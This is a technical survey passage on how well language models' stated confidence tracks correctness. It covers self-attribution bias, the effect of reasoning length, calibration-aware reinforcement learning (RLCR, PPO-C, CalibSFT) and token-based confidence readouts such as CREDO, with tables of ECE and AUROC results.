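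Models were more confident on average in answers presented as their own, by 0.158 for P(True), 0.181 for stated percentages and 0.268 for phrases. The effect varied widely between models. For percentages, it was 0.354 for Qwen3-30B but only 0.015 for Llama-3.1-70B. For GPT-5.2, the differences on the three measures were 0.076, 0.112 and 0.222, respectively.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the model treats having given an answer as a reason to trust it. This would be sensible if the model had chosen the answer, but in these experiments the researchers had often supplied it themselves.

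Presenting an answer as the user's lowered the ECE, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend this as a simple remedy for overconfidence. However, only one option in four was correct, so almost anything that lowered confidence would have reduced the ECE. They found the same pattern on questions without listed options, but they report no AUROC, so it is unclear whether presenting answers this way helps identify errors.

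### Whether a poor readout can improve

Verbalized confidence carries information that token probabilities lack, and some of it can be useful. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that verbalized confidence and calibrated label probability each helped predict abstention in all four models tested, even after accounting for the other. In reasoning models, the extra information can also help predict whether an answer is correct. When Gemini 3 Flash answered MMLU-Pro questions, label probability added almost nothing to stated confidence as a predictor of correctness.

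Poor calibration may also come from how the model turns its internal information into a number. Miao and Ungar used a probe to estimate a model's accuracy on a question, then steered its stated confidence to match. This improved calibration by a factor of four to seven. The steered confidence is the probe's estimate, and the probe was trained on labelled answers, but the experiment shows that the information was available inside the model. Steering directions computed from base models also worked on their instruction-tuned versions. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, steering with the base model's direction lowered the average stated confidence from 88% to 11%, so post-training had not removed that direction.

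*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* compared the stated confidence of a small model, Gemma 3 4B, with probes of its internal information. On trivia questions, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, while the best probe reached 0.837. Fine-tuning the model on confidence targets based on the consistency of its own repeated answers raised the AUROC of its stated confidence to 0.774, although an earlier attempt with a narrower set of examples had lowered it.

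## Improving verbalized confidence through reasoning and training

Researchers have tried to improve verbalized confidence by having the model reason before it states a number and by training it to state better numbers. In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) tested how reasoning affects the confidence stated by DeepSeek-R1-32B, a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They used 270 open-ended questions, mostly about facts or mathematics, and controlled how long the model reasoned. If it stopped too early, a program added the word "Wait" to make it continue. When it reached its token budget, the program ended the reasoning and the model gave its answer and a confidence.

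Without reasoning, the stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.56. With a few hundred tokens of reasoning, this rose to 0.80, and accuracy rose from 41% to 63%. Average confidence stayed near 95% for right answers and fell to about 80% for wrong ones, so the model was still overconfident, but its stated confidence had become useful for ranking right answers above wrong ones.

The table separates the two main kinds of question. For comparison, Podolak and Verma computed semantic entropy from ten answers written without reasoning, which together used about as many tokens as one answer with 200 tokens of reasoning.

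| Questions | Confidence score | Tokens used | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Stated, no reasoning | 16 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Facts | Stated, 200 tokens of reasoning | 223 | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| Facts | Semantic entropy | 177 | 0.47 | 0.89 |
| Mathematics | Stated, no reasoning | 15 | 0.27 | 0.59 |
| Mathematics | Stated, 200 tokens of reasoning | 222 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Mathematics | Semantic entropy | 241 | 0.25 | 0.86 |

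Reasoning barely changed accuracy on factual questions but greatly improved the ranking, so the gain cannot come from better answers. The answers with reasoning also used about 14 times as many tokens, which removes one of the main advantages of verbalized confidence, its low compute use.

Other models show a similar benefit. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts built from the same 32-billion-parameter models. The reasoning models did better on ECE, Brier score and AUROC in 33 of 36 combinations of model and dataset. On one set of factual questions, the reasoning version of GLM-4 was less accurate than the non-reasoning version (0.570 against 0.640) but had a lower ECE (0.209 against 0.246) and a higher AUROC (0.721 against 0.643).

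Tao and colleagues found that reasoning reduced the proportion of highly overconfident predictions by more than 20%. On average, the models that reasoned were much better calibrated and slightly better at ranking than those that didn't. Those averages compare different models, but the Qwen3 models also improved when reasoning was switched on.

### Exploring alternative answers

Podolak and Verma propose that reasoning works like sampling. A model might write "Cambridge", consider London, and then return to Cambridge. This puts some of its possible answers into the text, and the confidence it states can reflect how seriously it considered each one.

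To test this, Podolak and Verma gave only the reasoning to a second model, GPT-4o-mini, and had it estimate which answer DeepSeek would give. The entropy of these estimates predicted DeepSeek's errors about as well as DeepSeek's stated confidence did (AUROC 0.841 versus 0.851 at the longest reasoning budget). Podolak and Verma conclude that DeepSeek has no hidden estimate of its uncertainty to report and must generate alternatives first.

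The experiment does not support such a strong conclusion. The rank correlation between the two scores was only 0.57, so they often disagreed about individual answers. The prompt also told DeepSeek to keep re-evaluating its confidence as it reasoned, so the second model could have picked up explicit statements of doubt. Probes on other models' hidden states can also predict correctness without any written reasoning. A better reading is that models have some information about whether they are correct from the start, and reasoning helps them express it.

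Yoon and colleagues tested the role of alternatives more directly by removing passages where the model explored other approaches or backtracked, which made calibration significantly worse. Asking the model to reason about its confidence added little. Ordinary chat models also became better calibrated when the prompt included examples of exploratory reasoning, which suggests that the style of reasoning matters more than special training.

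If this explanation is right, reasoning narrows the difference between stated confidence and agreement among samples. It does not necessarily bring stated confidence closer to the token probabilities of the final answer, which are often near 1 after reasoning.

### Evidence against a general benefit

More reasoning does not always help. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) tested how well Gemini 2.5 Flash could predict the confidence that human experts had assigned to statements in reports by the IPCC, the United Nations climate panel. As the reasoning budget rose from 0 to 384 tokens, the model's overconfidence grew from 6 to 21.3 percentage points. Overconfidence here means overestimating the experts' confidence, which is different from the model being overconfident in its own answers.

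*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) examined questions that models got wrong at every level of reasoning. Going from low to high reasoning raised the ECE on these questions by 7 percentage points for OpenAI's o3-mini and by 2 for Claude. Because accuracy on these questions is zero, the ECE equals the average stated confidence, so the models became more confident in their wrong answers. They may also have become more confident in their right answers, which this selection excludes, so the results don't show whether calibration got worse overall.

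One possible cause is that a model commits to a wrong idea early and then mostly writes text that supports it. Hiremath and Hiremath (2026) call this hypothesis lock-in in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, but they tested only one small model at several budgets, on 47 trick questions.

Other results depend on the task and the model. In *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025), which used tasks with several correct solutions, models that reasoned at length became less confident as the tasks got more complex, while models that reasoned briefly stayed highly confident even as they missed more of the solutions. *Thinking Out Loud* (2025) found that longer reasoning went with lower accuracy and lower stated confidence, and that the ECE of small models rose modestly beyond 10,000 tokens. The models set their own reasoning length in that comparison and probably wrote more on harder questions,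 so length may not have caused the change. Reasoning can also disturb other signals, as it did with the semantic confidence of base models in mathematics.

Together, these studies suggest that some reasoning helps when it brings up real alternatives, and that extra length has no reliable benefit.

### Why a reward for correctness ignores the stated number

In ordinary RLVR, a response gets a reward of 1 if its answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A correct response gets the same reward whether it states 10% or 99% confidence, so the reward doesn't favor either number. The reward also encourages guessing, because a wrong guess scores no lower than an admission of ignorance.

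Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a penalty based on the Brier score, a method they call RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). If z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, the reward is

$$R = z - (q-z)^2$$

Suppose the answer has a probability p of being correct. The expected reward is then

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p\,\bigl[1-(q-1)^2\bigr] - (1-p)\,q^2 = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

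The last term is zero when q = p and lowers the reward otherwise, so stating the true probability maximizes the average reward. If an answer has a 0.7 chance of being right, stating 0.7 earns 0.49 on average, while stating 1.0 earns 0.40. A scoring rule with this property is called proper.

A model that states its true probability p of being correct receives an expected reward of p², which increases with p, so the reward also favours the answer most likely to be correct. The Brier penalty alone would not favour that answer, because a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 would receive no penalty, while an honest answer with p = 0.7 would receive an average penalty of 0.21.

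The choice of penalty matters too. The logarithmic score is also proper, but it has no upper limit on the penalty. Adding it to the correctness reward gives an honest model

$$p + p\log p + (1-p)\log(1-p)$$

For p = 0.5 this is about −0.19, which is lower than the reward of 0 for a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0. Damani and colleagues prove that the combined reward favours both accuracy and honest confidence if the proper scoring rule has a bounded penalty and correctness has enough weight.

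The reward is also higher when a model's stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. If a model can tell which half of its answers have a 0.9 probability of being correct and which half have 0.5, stating those probabilities gives an average reward of 0.53, while stating 0.7 for every answer gives 0.49. But such differences are small. Stating 0.9 when the true probability is 0.7 lowers the average reward by only 0.04, so the incentive to state an exact probability is weak compared with the incentive to answer correctly.

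### Results on familiar and unfamiliar questions

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some or all of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions so that the model would often lack the information it needed. They also tested the trained models on six other datasets. In RLCR, the model reasons, answers, writes an analysis of its uncertainty and then states its confidence as a number.

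The table compares the RLVR model's stated confidence with its token confidence (here, the mean probability of the answer's tokens) and with scores from a second language model fine-tuned to judge the answers.

| Training and score | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Other accuracy | Other ECE | Other AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, stated | 0.397 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.533 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
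| RLVR, stated | 0.630 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.539 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLVR, token confidence | 0.630 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.539 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| RLVR, second model | 0.630 | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.539 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR, stated | 0.621 | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.562 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

After RLVR, stated confidence had an ECE equal to the error rate and an AUROC of 0.5, as happens when a model states nearly 100% confidence in every answer. RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA with little loss of accuracy. On other datasets, its ECE was still 0.21, about half that of the base model.

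Token confidence ranked the HotpotQA answers slightly better than RLCR's stated numbers did, although it was badly calibrated. RLCR trains the stated number directly on whether answers are correct, without using token probabilities, so it can succeed even if the two signals disagree.

The gains were smaller after training on mathematics. RLCR reduced the ECE on mathematical problems from 0.26 to 0.10, but its AUROC was 0.67, compared with 0.78 for the second model. Adding a short round of supervised training on examples of uncertainty analysis raised RLCR's AUROC to 0.78. On unfamiliar datasets, the extra training also improved calibration but lowered accuracy from 50.9% to 43.8%.

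Damani and colleagues then separated the effect of the reward from that of the written analysis. When they told the HotpotQA-trained RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE rose only from 0.03 to 0.09, and it used fewer than half as many tokens. Adding the analysis to the RLVR model reduced its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. Most of the improvement therefore came from the reward. On unfamiliar questions, the trained model's confidences were still often inconsistent, adding up to more than 1 across competing answers.

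### Correcting the reward model in RLHF

RLHF has an additional problem, because its reward comes from a model of human preferences that can give higher rewards to responses with higher stated confidence. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang et al., 2024) tested this by adding random confidence scores to two copies of the same response, from 7 to 10 for one copy and from 0 to 3 for the other. The reward models consistently gave the copy with the higher score a higher reward, even for responses that people had rejected. Training with such a reward therefore raises stated confidence for both good and bad responses.

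They propose two corrections to PPO, a common algorithm for the reinforcement learning in RLHF. The first, PPO-M, fine-tunes the reward model on the same kind of pairs, so that it prefers high confidence for chosen responses and low confidence for rejected ones. The second, PPO-C, leaves the reward model unchanged. It removes the confidence from the response, obtains a reward r̂ for the rest, and adjusts it:

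$$r = \hat r + 2(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5)$$

Here s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, and r̄ is a running average of past rewards. If r̄ is 0.5 and a response earns 1.0 before the adjustment for confidence, stating 0.9 raises the final reward to 1.4 and stating 0.1 lowers it to 0.6. If the response earns less than r̄ before the adjustment, high confidence lowers the final reward instead.

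Neither method needs answers marked as correct, so both can be used for open-ended conversation. But the PPO-C adjustment is not a proper scoring rule. It is linear in the stated confidence s, so the value of s that maximizes expected reward is always 0 or 1. If a response has a 70% chance of beating the average reward by 0.5 and a 30% chance of falling short by 0.5, the model does best by stating 1.0.

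When Llama-3-8B answered directly, its average ECE over six datasets was 0.41 after ordinary PPO, 0.37 with PPO-M and 0.33 with PPO-C. The average AUROC was between 0.54 and 0.56 for all three. The corrections therefore made the model somewhat less overconfident, but its stated confidence was not much more useful for identifying errors. Scores on two tests of general conversation stayed close to those of ordinary PPO. Leng and colleagues also reduced the ECE of DPO models with a version of the first correction. These methods remove one cause of inflated confidence, but they don't tie stated confidence to token probabilities.

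### The numbers a model already states

A proper reward can improve a number only if the model sometimes writes a better one. Reinforcement learning samples responses, scores them and makes the better ones more likely. Wang and colleagues, who found that reasoning models rarely state a confidence below 0.5, show that this slows learning. If a model writes confidence value i with probability π_i, and that value has an average reward of u_i, the gradient for its logit η_i is

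$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

where J is the average reward over all the values the model might write. A rarely written value has a small π_i, so its logit hardly changes even if its reward is high.

Suppose an answer has a 0.3 chance of being right, and the model states its confidence as either 0.95 or 0.3. If it writes 0.3 only 1% of the time, the gradient for that value is about 0.004. If it writes each value half the time, the gradient is about 0.106, or 25 times as large. The model can still learn to write 0.3 in the first case, but it starts very slowly. With eight sampled responses per question, 0.3 would not appear at all for 92% of such questions.

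When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, the ECE fell during training, but the model kept using a few high confidence values. Its accuracy dropped by 39.1% from an easier set of mathematical problems to a harder one, while its average confidence dropped by only 9.7%.

The proposed remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised training before reinforcement learning. It uses 50 sampled responses to each question and gives each response a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the response's own correctness label (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 60% of the responses are right, each right one gets a target of 0.8 and each wrong one 0.3. The average target is still 0.6, but the model also learns to give right responses higher confidence than wrong responses to the same question.

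About 61% of these targets are exactly 0 or 1, so the researchers select equal numbers of examples for each target value. The model learns to state its confidence from all responses, but it learns reasoning and answers only from correct ones, to avoid training it to write mistakes. The training questions were all mathematical, while the table shows averages over eight mathematical and eight general datasets.

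| Training of Qwen3-8B | Maths accuracy | Maths ECE | Maths AUROC | General accuracy | General ECE | General AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 0.593 | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.454 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| RLVR | 0.642 | 0.315 | 0.732 | 0.439 | 0.515 | 0.642 |
| CalibSFT | 0.585 | 0.142 | 0.799 | 0.464 | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| RLCR | 0.653 | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.440 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.672 | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.457 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

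Starting from CalibSFT improved ECE and AUROC for all five reinforcement-learning methods that Wang and colleagues tried. On general questions, CalibSFT alone gave a lower AUROC than the original model, so supervised training on mathematics did not transfer well without reinforcement learning afterwards. RLCR alone raised AUROC considerably on both groups of datasets, so a narrow starting range hinders reinforcement learning but does not prevent it from improving the ranking.

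After this training, finer confidence scales worked better. On mathematics, the ECE was 0.159 with a scale of low, medium and high, and 0.086 with probabilities given to two decimal places. Dai and Wang had found no such advantage in models without this training.

Like RLCR, CalibSFT trains verbalized confidence on correctness, without using token probabilities as a target. Wang and colleagues report that it also improved the calibration of scores based on token probabilities and on agreement among samples, so the training may change more than the stated confidence.

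### Teaching a small model its own consistency

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, the study that raised the AUROC of Gemma 3 4B's stated confidence from 0.554 to 0.774, also shows what happens when supervised training lacks low targets. The researcher wanted to get the benefit of repeated sampling while generating only one answer. He or she sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions and set the target confidence by how many were correct, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Lin and colleagues had used accuracy as a target for GPT-3 in 2022, but they calculated it over groups of arithmetic questions.

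The researcher registered the plan and the criteria for success before collecting data. The plan kept only questions whose most common answer was correct, to avoid teaching the model wrong answers. This left 1,107 questions, most with a target of 95%. The model could fit these targets by writing 95% every time, and it learned to do nearly that. The AUROC of its stated confidence fell to 0.509, and the experiment failed under the registered criteria.

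The researcher then trained a version on all 2,000 questions, including those the model usually got wrong. This version had the higher AUROC, which also exceeded the 0.701 for a score based on first-token probabilities. A control model trained on the same answers with shuffled targets reached only 0.501, so the improvement depended on the targets and not just on practice with the format.

The rescued model almost always gave a confidence of 5% or 95%, because the ten sampled answers were all right or all wrong for 85% of the training questions. When it gave 95%, 77.1% of its answers were right, and when it gave 5%, 22.3% were right. These confidence levels rank answers well but are not calibrated, since the higher one is about 18 percentage points too high and the lower one about 17 points too low. Accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.7%. It had fallen just as much in the failed version, so training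 on wrong answers was probably not the cause.

Of the training methods here, this one comes closest to narrowing the difference between stated confidence and the model's distribution over answers. But its training targets are based on the number of correct answers, so each training question needs a reference answer. The ten-sample score also counts correct answers, which explains its AUROC of 0.999 in the study. For a new question without a reference answer, a user can measure how often the samples agree, but not how many are correct. The rescue was an unplanned analysis of one model with one random seed, and needs replication.

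### Replacing the written number

Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, argue that some of these problems come from sampling the number as text. If the true probability is 0.7 and a model writes 0.5 half the time and 0.9 the other half, its average is correct, but the sampling adds 0.04 to its expected squared error. A model can avoid this penalty by always writing the same number for a given response, and in practice trained models use only a handful of values. Gradients also can't pass through the sampling step, so training has to rely on rewards for individual samples.

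Their method, CREDO, reserves two tokens in the vocabulary, H and L. At the place where the confidence would go, a program reads their logits and computes

$$c = \frac{P(H)}{P(H)+P(L)} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_H-z_L)}}$$

This score is a differentiable function of the model's weights, so training can calculate exactly how to change them to bring c closer to its target. The target combines the response's correctness with the success rate of other responses to the same question. Reinforcement learning still trains the answer and the written analysis before it.

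Fan and colleagues compared CREDO with three other ways of training Qwen3-8B: GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm used here with only a correctness reward; RLCR; and DCPO, which rewards the answer and the confidence separately. They also scored each of these models by weighting the digits of its stated confidence by their probabilities. The table shows the results on mathematics, averaged over three training runs.

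| Training | ECE, written number | AUROC, written number | ECE, weighted digits | AUROC, weighted digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.472 | 0.644 | 0.442 | 0.765 |
| GRPO | 0.199 | 0.775 | 0.192 | 0.864 |
| RLCR | 0.159 | 0.831 | 0.163 | 0.852 |
| DCPO | 0.217 | 0.848 | 0.188 | 0.858 |

In a single run, CREDO had an ECE of 0.094 and an AUROC of 0.933. Calibration became much worse when Fan and colleagues turned off the direct training of the readout, so reading two tokens without that training is not enough for good calibration.

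The weighted digits raised the AUROC in every row but changed calibration much less. With this score, the model trained only for correctness ranked its answers about as well as the two models trained to state better confidences. Some of the ranking improvement from those methods was therefore already available in its digit probabilities.

CREDO also gives users more confidence cut-offs to choose from, with 372 on mathematics compared with 15 for RLCR. When each model answered only the half of the mathematical questions it was most confident about, CREDO was right on 98.6% and RLCR on 95.2%. CREDO was more accurate overall, so better confidence estimates explain only part of this difference.

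CREDO uses a ratio of two token probabilities as its confidence score, rather than verbalized confidence. The score is much like P(True), except that training has tied the two tokens to correctness. A person who sees only the model's text cannot see the score unless the provider computes it and displays it with the answer.
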